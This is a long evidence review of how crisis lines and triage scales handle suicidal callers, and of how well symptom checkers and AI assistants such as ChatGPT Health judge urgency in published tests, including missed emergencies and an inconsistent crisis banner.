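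Crisis lines differ most in what they do when a caller may be about to attempt suicide. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* (Heinz, Mergl and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two traditions. American lines certified by the American Association of Suicidology try to solve the problem with the caller, but will call the emergency services even if that breaches confidentiality. Lines in the Samaritans tradition listen without telling callers what to do, protect their anonymity and respect their right to make their own decisions, including whether to die. These lines do not consistently require staff to intervene against a caller's wishes. Germany's main crisis line, which answers about 1.8 million calls a year, likewise does not require a standard risk assessment or a rescue.

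### A clinical scale from A to G

The *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* has seven codes, each with a time limit or a type of response.

| Code | Response | Typical presentations | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency services, immediately | Someone is endangering themselves or others now | Alerts ambulance, police or fire service; may keep the caller on the line until help arrives |
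| B | Face to face within 4 hours | Acute suicidal thoughts with a clear plan or means; very dangerous behaviour linked to psychosis, delirium or dementia | Sends a crisis or hospital liaison team, or advises going to A&E if the person needs medical care |
| C | Within 24 hours | Suicidal thoughts without a plan; rapidly worsening psychosis or severe mood disorder; isolation or abuse of a vulnerable person | Arranges assessment by a crisis, liaison or community team, sometimes with contact the same day |
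| D | Within 72 hours | Serious distress in severe mental illness, without suicidal thoughts; early psychosis | Arranges assessment by a liaison or community team |
| E | Within 4 weeks | Stable, but needs a specialist assessment or a treatment review | Books a clinic or community team appointment |
| F | Another provider | A service outside mental health fits better | Advises the caller or telephones the other service |
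| G | Advice or information | A question from a patient or carer, or a case that needs more detail | Answers, or collects more information |

How long a suicidal caller waits, up to four hours or up to 24, depends largely on whether they have a clear plan or means, and the clinician usually knows only what the caller chooses to disclose. The code also depends on social support. Code C applies especially when nobody capable is there to help, while code E can cover a moderate risk if the person has good support. For codes B to E, the scale also suggests giving a point of contact in case the situation changes.

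The scale is more cautious than a crisis line. Under it, anyone with suicidal thoughts should see a clinician within a day, even if they have no plan, whereas a crisis line would handle many of the same people in one conversation.

A triage scale is reliable if clinicians who assess the same case choose the same code, and valid if the people it ranks as most urgent do need help most urgently. Sands, Elsom and colleagues, who developed the UK scale, studied its reliability in 2016. Victoria tested a draft of its scale at 13 sites in 2008, and the University of Melbourne evaluated it. Agreement between clinicians does not rule out under-triage, because they may agree on a code that is too low.

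To measure under-triage, researchers would have to follow people given the lower codes and count how many attempted suicide or needed emergency care soon afterwards. No study of this kind appears to have been published for either scale, so nobody knows how often these lines under-triage. Research on general telephone triage does not provide this rate either, and the Copenhagen study of missed emergencies excluded psychiatric calls.

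### What researchers heard on crisis calls

There is more evidence about what happens during crisis line calls, because some lines have let researchers listen in. In *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American network that preceded 988. They found that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk and that centres varied greatly in quality.

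*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a later systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), gives details for 1,431 of these calls. Helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of them. In 15.6%, they fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. Four helpers told a suicidal caller to go ahead with suicide. In two cases, the research team started an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

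The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which became 988 in 2022, set standards for assessing suicide risk soon after it opened in 2005. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) describes how a committee wrote them after reviewing research and practice. Counsellors should ask every caller at least three questions, according to *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content* (Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues). The questions are whether the caller is thinking of suicide now, has thought of it in the past two months, and has ever attempted it. If the caller answers "no" to one, the counsellor should still ask the others, though a caller may volunteer the answer first. The standards also cover the caller's desire to die, capability, intent and "buffers", such as close ties to other people.

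Counsellors do not always ask callers about suicide. In 2014, Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian lines. According to a summary by Hoffberg and colleagues, counsellors at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls and past attempts in 27%, compared with 52% and 10% at other centres. Some callers had probably raised the subject already. In Germany, Heinz and colleagues surveyed 893 counsellors. Only one reported asking in every call, and 25.6% asked only if the caller mentioned suicide first. Waiting for the caller to mention it is a weak policy, because about half of people who died by suicide had not directly said they were suicidal, according to a review cited in *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* (Hunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2018).

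In the Mishara study, callers' moods improved more, and fewer callers hung up, when the helper was supportive, made good contact and worked with the caller on the problem.

The strongest evidence that training can change this comes from a randomised trial that Gould and others ran across the Lifeline between 2008 and 2009. Some centres received a suicide intervention course earlier than others, and monitors rated 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call, and also seemed less overwhelmed and more hopeful. Trained counsellors explored reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying more often, but they were no more likely to ask about plans, intent or earlier attempts. Helpers can evidently get better at supporting suicidal callers without getting better at assessing their risk, so a service has to check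 both skills.

Experience seems to help too. In a study of 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec, also led by Mishara, risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours' experience, compared with 12.2% for less experienced helpers. Paid staff did no better overall than volunteers.

### What callers report afterwards

Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called the Lifeline in 2020 or 2021. Almost all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Just over half had attempted suicide at some point, and a similar share had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called.

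The sample nonetheless favours good results. Counsellors chose whom to invite and left out callers who needed emergency services. Some of those invited refused or could not be reached, and the study could not include anyone who died in the two weeks between the call and the interview. Callers also had to judge what they would have done without the call, which nobody can know for certain.

Observers report smaller changes than callers do. In the Quebec calls, monitors rated urgency, meaning how close each caller was to acting. It fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and stayed the same in 76%. The scale measures plans and timing, so a caller may feel much better without a change in rating, and callers' reports and monitors' ratings can both be accurate. But a service that judged itself only by callers' gratitude would miss the calls in which urgency rose.

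Text services, the closest human equivalent to an AI assistant, show a similar but weaker pattern. In surveys summarised by Gould and colleagues, nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line found the conversation helpful, as did two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's online chat. Nearly half of the suicidal users of each service felt less suicidal at the end. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found consistent short-term reductions in distress and suicidal thoughts after telephone and text support. The exception was a moderated peer-support forum, which had mixed effects and some risk of harm.

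The relief often does not last. In the 2025 study, 40.8% of callers had had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview, close to the 43.2% in a 2007 study. The Lifeline therefore offers follow-up calls. In an earlier evaluation of those calls, which had no comparison group, about 80% of the people interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe.

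### Referrals and safety plans

This research provides little evidence that advising people to contact another service helps them, though such advice is the most common thing an AI assistant can offer. About half of the callers in the 2025 study remembered receiving a referral for mental health care. Those callers were no less likely than the others to have suicidal thoughts again, and no more likely to say that the call had helped a lot. Counsellors may have referred people with harder problems, which would hide any benefit of the referrals.

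Many people also don't act on a referral. In an earlier study of 654 Lifeline callers given referrals, 41.9% had used them about two weeks later. Among callers given mental health referrals, 76.7% of those already in treatment had used them, compared with only 26.1% of the rest, who presumably needed them most. The Veterans Crisis Line does better. It passes referrals to coordinators inside the veterans' health system, and 71% of callers who had not recently used that system came in for care within a week. The handover may explain only part of the difference, because veterans have a dedicated health service and many other American callers do not.

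Counsellors can also help a caller to write a safety plan, a short list of steps to take if suicidal thoughts return. Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, list six parts:

1. The warning signs that a crisis is starting.
2. Things the person can do alone to cope.
3. People and places that offer distraction.
4. People to ask for help.
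5. Professional and emergency contacts.
6. Ways to make the home safer.

Among patients leaving emergency departments, safety planning combined with follow-up calls was associated with less suicidal behaviour and more use of treatment. Evidence from crisis lines is much more limited. In the 2025 study, 73.4% of callers who had made a plan for a future crisis said that the call had done "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of callers who had not. But suicidal thoughts returned about as often in both groups. The plans may still have helped, since they are meant for use when such thoughts return, but the study did not measure whether callers used them.

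Shields and colleagues surveyed 97 Missouri staff, who rated safety planning highly, with average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5. Staff with graduate degrees were somewhat less positive. In interviews, staff said that some callers are too upset to think through the steps, and that others have problems with work or housing that a plan can't fix. One counsellor said that some calls were spent entirely on overcoming obstacles to one part of the plan.

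### Whether crisis lines prevent deaths

The evidence that crisis lines prevent deaths is much weaker than the evidence that they bring relief during a call. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines up to 2018 and judged 80% of them to have a high risk of bias. The only study with a low risk compared older people in Hong Kong who used a telephone helpline with others of their age. The suicide rate was 2.6 times as high among the users. This does not mean that the helpline did harm, because people seek out such services when they are already in danger, but it does show that the helpline was reaching the right people.

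Early studies summarised by Jaycox and colleagues gave little evidence that crisis lines reduce suicide across whole populations. The suicide rate in Los Angeles County rose after a crisis line opened there in the 1960s. A study in Kansas City found that callers resembled people who attempt suicide more than people who die by it. Canadian provinces with more crisis centres had lower suicide rates, but the researchers did not test whether this could be due to chance. In the 1970s, Litman tested weekly phone calls to people at risk of suicide, which continued for an average of 18 months. The people called became less depressed and made better use of professional help than a control group, but no fewer of them died by suicide. Suicide is so rare that a small trial could easily miss a real effect on deaths.

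The most encouraging evidence comes from an analysis that Patel, Liu and Jena published in April 2026 of suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched in July 2022. They compared actual deaths up to December 2024 with the number projected from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected. Deaths from cancer did not change, and young people in England, which had no similar launch, saw no comparable fall in suicides.

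The comparison between states is more informative than the national total.

| Group | Rise in answered calls | Suicides compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest rise in calls (ages 15–34) | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest rise in calls (ages 15–34) | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |
| Adults aged 65 or over, nationally | – | 4.5% lower |

Suicides were furthest below projection in the states where 988 calls rose most, as we would expect if 988 saves lives. But they were also 10.6% below projection in the states where calls rose least, close to the national figure. Something else was probably also lowering suicides, or the projection was too high. The 7.6-percentage-point gap between the two groups of states is a more cautious estimate of what the extra calls might have achieved, and even that assumes the states were otherwise alike.

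Patel acknowledges in Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, that 988 may not be the only cause of the drop in deaths. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* includes the same caution. An earlier policy review, *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, reports only "some evidence" that crisis lines prevent suicide. That still seems about right, although the evidence is now stronger.

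### Sending help without consent

A counsellor who thinks a caller may be about to die can ask the emergency services to find the caller. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) explains that the Lifeline permits this without the caller's consent if there is no less invasive way to keep the caller alive. Counsellors should first try "active engagement", working with the caller on a way to stay safe. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) also has a section on confirming that emergency services made contact. Both documents are older than the 988 number, but Gould and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the switch had not changed best practice for counsellors.

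The 2016 study by Gould, Lake and others also gives the best figures on how often this happens. Counsellors at eight centres reported on 491 calls in which they had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. They sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6% of these calls. In 76.4%, the caller helped find a way to stay safe, which could include agreeing to an emergency visit. The shares add up to 101%, so a few calls must count in both groups.

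The rate must be far lower among all callers, since most are not at imminent risk. In a German survey, 3.6% of counsellors had called an ambulance or the police in their most recent call with an at-risk caller. The survey counted anyone with recurrent suicidal thoughts as at risk, so the two countries' figures are not directly comparable.

Supporters of dispatch can point to Hunt and colleagues, who describe time-limited periods of acute intensity in suicidal crises, so getting somebody through one night may save their life. A person who refuses help at the worst moment may also be glad of it a week later. Some of those at greatest risk never call. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022) notes a belief that people whose friends or relatives call for them may be in more danger than those who call for themselves.

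Opponents object on principle, in the Samaritans tradition, and because of the consequences. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* links police involvement in such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings, and notes that emergency departments often have limited mental health services. The evidence for those harms comes from research on calls to 911, the general emergency number, so the risk may differ when 988 dispatches responders.

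Callers' fear of dispatch may also affect what they say. A counsellor in the Missouri study described callers who insisted they were fine once the questions turned to safety at home, and others who heard the word "emergency" and thought of hospital. If callers hide their intentions to avoid the police, the power to send help makes triage less accurate for the people it is meant to protect. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

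Who gets a visit also depends partly on which counsellor happens to answer. In the 2016 study, the odds of sending help without the caller's collaboration were 2.3 times as high for volunteers as for paid staff. Those odds fell by 8% for every four extra hours a week that a counsellor spent answering calls. Volunteers may have received different calls, but some dispatches seem to happen because the counsellor can't think of anything else to try.

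Neither side can show whether unwanted dispatch saves more people than it harms. The 2016 study relied on counsellors' reports, and the 2025 study did not interview people who had needed emergency services. The case for dispatch is strongest when an attempt is already under way, because the counsellor then knows the danger is real. It is weaker the more the counsellor has to guess what the caller will do next. Sending a mobile crisis team could reduce the harm in either case. According to *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?*, these teams typically include a licensed clinician who assesses the person and connects them to further care.

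### Why nobody can predict suicide well for one person

Deaths by suicide are rare even among people at raised risk, which limits any method of prediction. In the Hong Kong study, the suicide rate among older men who used the helpline was 86.3 per 100,000. If this is a yearly rate, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, given to 100,000 such men, would flag 69 of the 86 who die within the year, along with about 20,000 who do not. Only one in 290 flagged men would die that year, as would 17 of the men not flagged. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, which would be an extraordinary achievement, only one in 62 flagged men would die.

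A counsellor has one advantage over that test, because somebody who says they intend to die tonight is in far more danger than the average helpline user. But the counsellor has to judge the risk over the next few hours rather than the next year, and from one conversation.

Callers' own assessments of their risk are somewhat informative. Gould and colleagues asked people how likely they had been, when they rang, to act on their suicidal thoughts. Of those who said "extremely likely", 51.6% had suicidal thoughts again after the call, compared with 27.9% of those who said "not at all likely". But the "not at all likely" group was much larger (111 people against 31), so it included about 31 people whose thoughts returned, compared with 16 in the "extremely likely" group. A service that followed up only the "extremely likely" group would have missed more people whose thoughts returned than it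 reached. These figures are for suicidal thoughts, not attempts, but the same can happen with any outcome if the low-risk group is large enough.

Counsellors also rely on indirect signs. Hunt and colleagues asked 137 Australian crisis workers to rate 11 of them, and the ratings fell into three patterns: mood, hopelessness and anger. The patterns varied with the caller's gender. Reckless behaviour, for example, belonged to the anger pattern for men but to none for women. These ratings describe how workers think but do not show that they are right. Few studies compare helpline counsellors' judgements with what callers later do. *The Judgment of Future Suicide-Related Behavior* did so, but it had 34 counsellors judge 45 young people over six months, a sample too small to establish how accurate such judgements are.

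Successful help makes accuracy even harder to measure. If a counsellor recognises that a caller is in danger and talks them through it, the caller survives, and the correct judgement looks like a false alarm in the records.

Risk levels are still useful for deciding whom to see first. Code A on the UK scale hardly depends on prediction, because the danger is already present. The lower codes depend on it more, so a low code is a poor reason to deny a suicidal person help. A counsellor can ask the three Lifeline questions and start a safety plan without first predicting whether the caller will attempt suicide. Counsellors should also ask again about intent to die before the call ends, because in the 2007 study, the strength of callers' intent at that point was the best independent predictor of whether they were suicidal some weeks later.

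## How well do online triage tools and AI assistants judge urgency?

In written tests, AI assistants choose a reasonable level of urgency for most cases but miss some emergencies. Nobody knows how often they miss real users' emergencies, because nearly all the evidence comes from invented cases. Researchers have tried a few older online tools on real patients, but those studies are too small and too different from one another to give a clear error rate.

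### Fixed questions and free conversation

Symptom checkers are websites or apps that ask users about a health problem. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that they generally suggest possible diagnoses, a course of action, or both. NHS 111 online, which opened in England in late 2017, suggests only a course of action. It runs on a version of the telephone service's software, and *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* explains that patients answer its questions without a call handler.

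Users of NHS 111 online pick a main symptom from about 120 topics, and each answer determines the next question. The NHS tells them that the more questions they get, the less serious the problem is likely to be. The site asks for the user's location to find local services, but it needs personal details only if it refers the user to one. *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online* (2023) lists self-care advice, a call back from a clinician and a directly booked appointment among the possible results.

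Because the tool follows fixed rules, the same answers lead to the same recommendation, and a reviewer can trace a mistake to the question that caused it. But the result depends on the user choosing the right topic. NHS England instructs telephone advisers to seek clinical advice when a caller has no single main symptom, whereas somebody filling in the form alone has to choose one. This may be hard for a person who cannot sleep, has chest tightness and is thinking about death. The form also cannot detect hesitation, which might lead a nurse to ask again.

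AI assistants use a language model, which has no list of topics and no fixed order of questions. The model generates replies using patterns it learned from a large amount of text and from later training in how to respond. Users can therefore describe several problems at once in their own words. The assistant can ask follow-up questions, but it is not guaranteed to start with the most dangerous possibility. It may also give different advice if it receives the same message twice, and a reviewer has no set of rules to check afterwards.

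There is little evidence on whether NHS 111 online judges urgency correctly. Its activity figures show only where the algorithm sends people. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports 661,987 completed sessions in April 2024. The tool recommended primary care in 43% of these, emergency treatment in 11%, an ambulance in 10% and self-care in only 8%. It is probably about as cautious as the telephone handlers, since it shares their software, but testing its accuracy would require comparing its recommendations with a clinician's judgement or with what happened to the users.

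### Rule-based tools with real patients

Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for studies that made this kind of comparison. They accepted only prospective studies, which collect data as care happens, and excluded invented cases. They searched databases up to November 2025, checked reference lists, and found four studies, none of which covered NHS 111 online. Although the review's title refers to AI, all the tools were rule-based, so it offers no direct evidence about language models.

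| Country of study | Standard for comparison | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | 17.2% (151 of 877) | 29% (255 of 877) |
| Canada | Doctor's assessment | 2% (9 of 581) | 27% (76 of 281 emergency department patients) |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | 11% (14 of 126) | 8% (10 of 126) |
| United States | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | 12.5% (2 of 16) | Not reported |

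Much of the variation in under-triage rates comes from how the studies defined under-triage. The Canadian researchers counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, whereas the Finnish researchers counted every recommendation less urgent than the nurse's. The Finnish researchers considered only 21 of their 877 assessments potentially dangerous and classed the other 97.6% as safe. They reviewed the 21 individually and concluded that none had compromised a patient's safety.

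The studies also include few emergencies, where accuracy matters most. The Canadian tool recognised all 10 emergencies it encountered, but a tool that misses one emergency in ten would have about a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated that 91% of recommendations were safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. That interval is too wide to support any firm conclusion about safety, and they describe the estimate as exploratory.

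No study reported a serious adverse event attributed to a tool, but this is weak reassurance because none of the four assessed adverse events as an outcome. Alamoudi and colleagues judged the three studies that used a clinician's decision as the standard to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the studies selected patients. The Dutch study compared the tool's result with a nurse's decision for only 126 of 4,456 respondents. A nurse's decision is also an imperfect standard, since clinicians using the same software on NHS 111 calls reached very different decisions.

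None of the four studies checked whether accuracy differed between social groups, although some had the data to do so. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, the NHS announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of a language model on this task is reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The test began two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed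 the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether somebody had commented on how serious the problem was.

The prompt required the model to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already used clinical guidelines to set a single right level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels, either of which was acceptable, for the other half. Where two levels were acceptable, 96% of responses matched one of them.

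| Right answer | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses, mostly by one level, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

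The emergency figure rests on only four vignettes of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer raised the small number of emergencies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by also testing four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triaged responses |
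|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Adding the textbook cases lowers the rate of missed emergencies from 51.6% to 17.2% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the variations barely affected the output, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests. The study does show that the product could recognise well-known emergencies and still fail repeatedly on one that was getting worse. When explaining its answers in the asthma case, the product mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

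In the ambiguous cases, 13.3% of recommendations changed when someone commented on how serious the problem was, such as a friend offering reassurance, compared with 3.3% without such a comment. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, although Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise these. Even so, somebody else's reassurance could mislead an assistant about a person in distress, much as callers who play down their symptoms can mislead a call handler.

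The model's stated confidence was almost useless for spotting triage errors. It averaged 79.3% when the triage was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the link between confidence and accuracy disappeared among responses to the same vignette.

Clinical findings improved ChatGPT Health's triage most for minor problems. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95.3% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4% when it also had clinical findings. Most people who write to an assistant don't have these findings, and no blood test can show how close someone is to acting on suicidal thoughts.

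### A crisis banner that appears unpredictably

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner, separate from its written reply, that links to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem with the banner in a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought of a method of suicide and was asking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal test results, even though those results did not reduce the danger.

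The researchers added five scenarios at a reviewer's request, bringing the total to seven. One involved passive suicidal ideation and six involved active ideation, and each had two versions. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

The paper describes this pattern as "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity". The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the person had a method in mind, while a patient who had daily suicidal thoughts but no method received it in 23 of 32 responses. The evidence that the safeguard fails more often as danger rises, which would be alarming, is thin. Among the eight vignettes without a method, the banner appeared for three. If having a method made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about four times in ten.

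Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded to the reviewers that "no systematic relationship emerged" between the banner and clinical severity. The finding that the banner appears inconsistently still holds, and it is serious. The banner disappears when someone pastes in a normal blood test, so neither a user nor a worried relative can rely on it.

The study counted only the banner, so a missing banner does not mean that the written reply ignored the suicidal thoughts. In the 27-year-old's case, the model recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in every variant, with or without the banner. The study's doctors considered either that advice or going to the emergency department acceptable. Under the stricter UK scale, a person with suicidal thoughts should have a face-to-face assessment within 24 hours, even without a plan. The additional tests date from 27 January 2026, and OpenAI may have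 changed the banner since.

### How the answer format changes the result

The ChatGPT Health study used an exam-style prompt. The model had to choose a letter from A to D and state its confidence, could use only the information in the message, and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these rules affected the result. They tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, or its banner.

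The first experiment used a newly written asthma case and varied only the answer format. When asked to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in prose. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores performance.

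The second experiment contradicted that conclusion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the 60 original vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and asked a doctor to check the rewrites. They then gave six models both versions, with and without requiring them to choose a letter. They also used two of the six models to convert the prose answers into the four levels.

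| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the third. The scoring explains much of this. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage was scored as "24–48 hours", though these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present. The scale has no same-day level, so the AI judges had to round such advice up to "now" or down to "24–48 hours". Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

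Having the model answer with a single letter avoids the rounding, but it also removes any conditions the model would attach to its advice. Of the prose answers, 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In a real conversation, the patient could reply. It would be odd to assess a telephone nurse on their opening turn alone, but all four formats score the model's opening turn as if it were the final decision.

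This work is evidence against using 51.6% as a general rate at which AI misses emergencies. Given the original prompts, the six models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 responses to emergency vignettes, all of them to the asthma vignette without clinical findings. ChatGPT Health correctly answered the basic versions of three of the four emergency vignettes, before the researchers varied the patient or added comments. The doctor who audited the results also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

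Much of the original finding still holds. ChatGPT Health gave the less urgent answer in 28 of 32 asthma responses, and the replication also found under-triage of the symptom-only asthma case in all four formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their models wrote a new answer for each format, so a change in score may partly reflect a change in the advice. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the banner finding, because checking whether a banner appeared requires no interpretation.

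A patient with diabetes who is given conditional advice can check their blood sugar and follow the instruction that matches the reading. The equivalent advice for a suicidal person is to call for help if the thoughts get stronger, which leaves the decision to someone who may be least able to make it at that moment. This advice may be a sound first reply if the assistant then asks about immediate danger, but stopping there is risky.

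### Newer tests on depression and breathing problems

A July 2026 benchmark, *Large language models for late-life depression*, comes closer to mental health triage. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions from the viewpoint of older people or their carers to three assistants: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro), made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Two psychiatrists rated the replies against preset standards without knowing which assistant had written each one.

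The scale had five levels, from immediate emergency care to monitoring at home, including one for same-day assessment. The thirty questions that called for the highest level covered suicide risk, psychotic depression, severe self-neglect, and sudden confusion with a possible physical cause.

| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of high-risk questions | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
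| Severe under-triage of high-risk questions | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| All five crisis steps present | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Clinically consistent advice when asked again | 90.0% | 83.3% | 73.3% |

Over-triage ranged from 7.8% to 11.1% across all 90 questions, so these assistants did not achieve their results by recommending hospital for everybody. Even the best of them gave advice that was not urgent enough for 5 of the 30 high-risk questions (16.7%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 34%.

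The five crisis steps were:

1. Recognising how serious the situation was.
2. Recommending immediate emergency or crisis assessment.
3. Advising that the person should not be left alone.
4. Involving a relative or another trusted person.
5. Reducing access to means of harm.

The assistants most often left out the last three, which protect the person while help is on its way. Replies to carers had the same gap. For the 14 high-risk questions from carers, ChatGPT recommended emergency or crisis help in 13 replies but advised staying with the person in only 11. The figures for Doubao were 10 and 6. An assistant can therefore judge the urgency correctly and still not tell the family what to do until help arrives.

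The ranking of the three assistants is less certain than the general pattern, because Xiao and colleagues used paid subscriptions for ChatGPT and Gemini but the free version of Doubao, and asked everything in English. They also allowed no follow-up questions and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the question didn't mention. Some of the answers they counted as under-triage may therefore have been sensible conditional advice, as in the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

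When the researchers asked 30 of the questions again in new conversations, the urgency of the advice changed substantially for one question with ChatGPT, two with Gemini and four with Doubao. An average hides this inconsistency. Two families with the same question could get different advice on the same evening, whereas a rule-based tool, even when wrong, would give both the same answer.

A sister study by Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, allows a rough comparison with physical illness. It used a similar method, also in July 2026, for 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT under-triaged in 8% of its replies, Gemini in 16% and Grok, xAI's assistant, in 22%.

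ChatGPT and Gemini both did better on breathing problems than on late-life depression, but this may not mean that psychiatric emergencies are harder for them. ChatGPT made 4 errors in 50 questions on breathing problems and 5 in 30 on depression, a gap that chance could easily produce, and different experts wrote the two sets of questions. A real difference is plausible, because older people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, whereas severe breathlessness is easier to recognise from a description. Comparisons with telephone triage need the same caution. These benchmarks most resemble the simulated-caller studies, in which staff dealt safely with only 46% of high-risk contacts.

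### What people do with a chatbot's advice

All of these tests give the model a complete account of the problem, and none measures what a person does with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in the United Kingdom that tested both what people tell the model and how they use its reply. The 1,298 adults who took part were each asked to imagine experiencing up to two of ten medical scenarios at home. They had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

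| Who answered | Chose the right level of care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using the same models | Below 44.2% | Below 34.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was. Most choices of care level were wrong, though participants did better than the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five levels.

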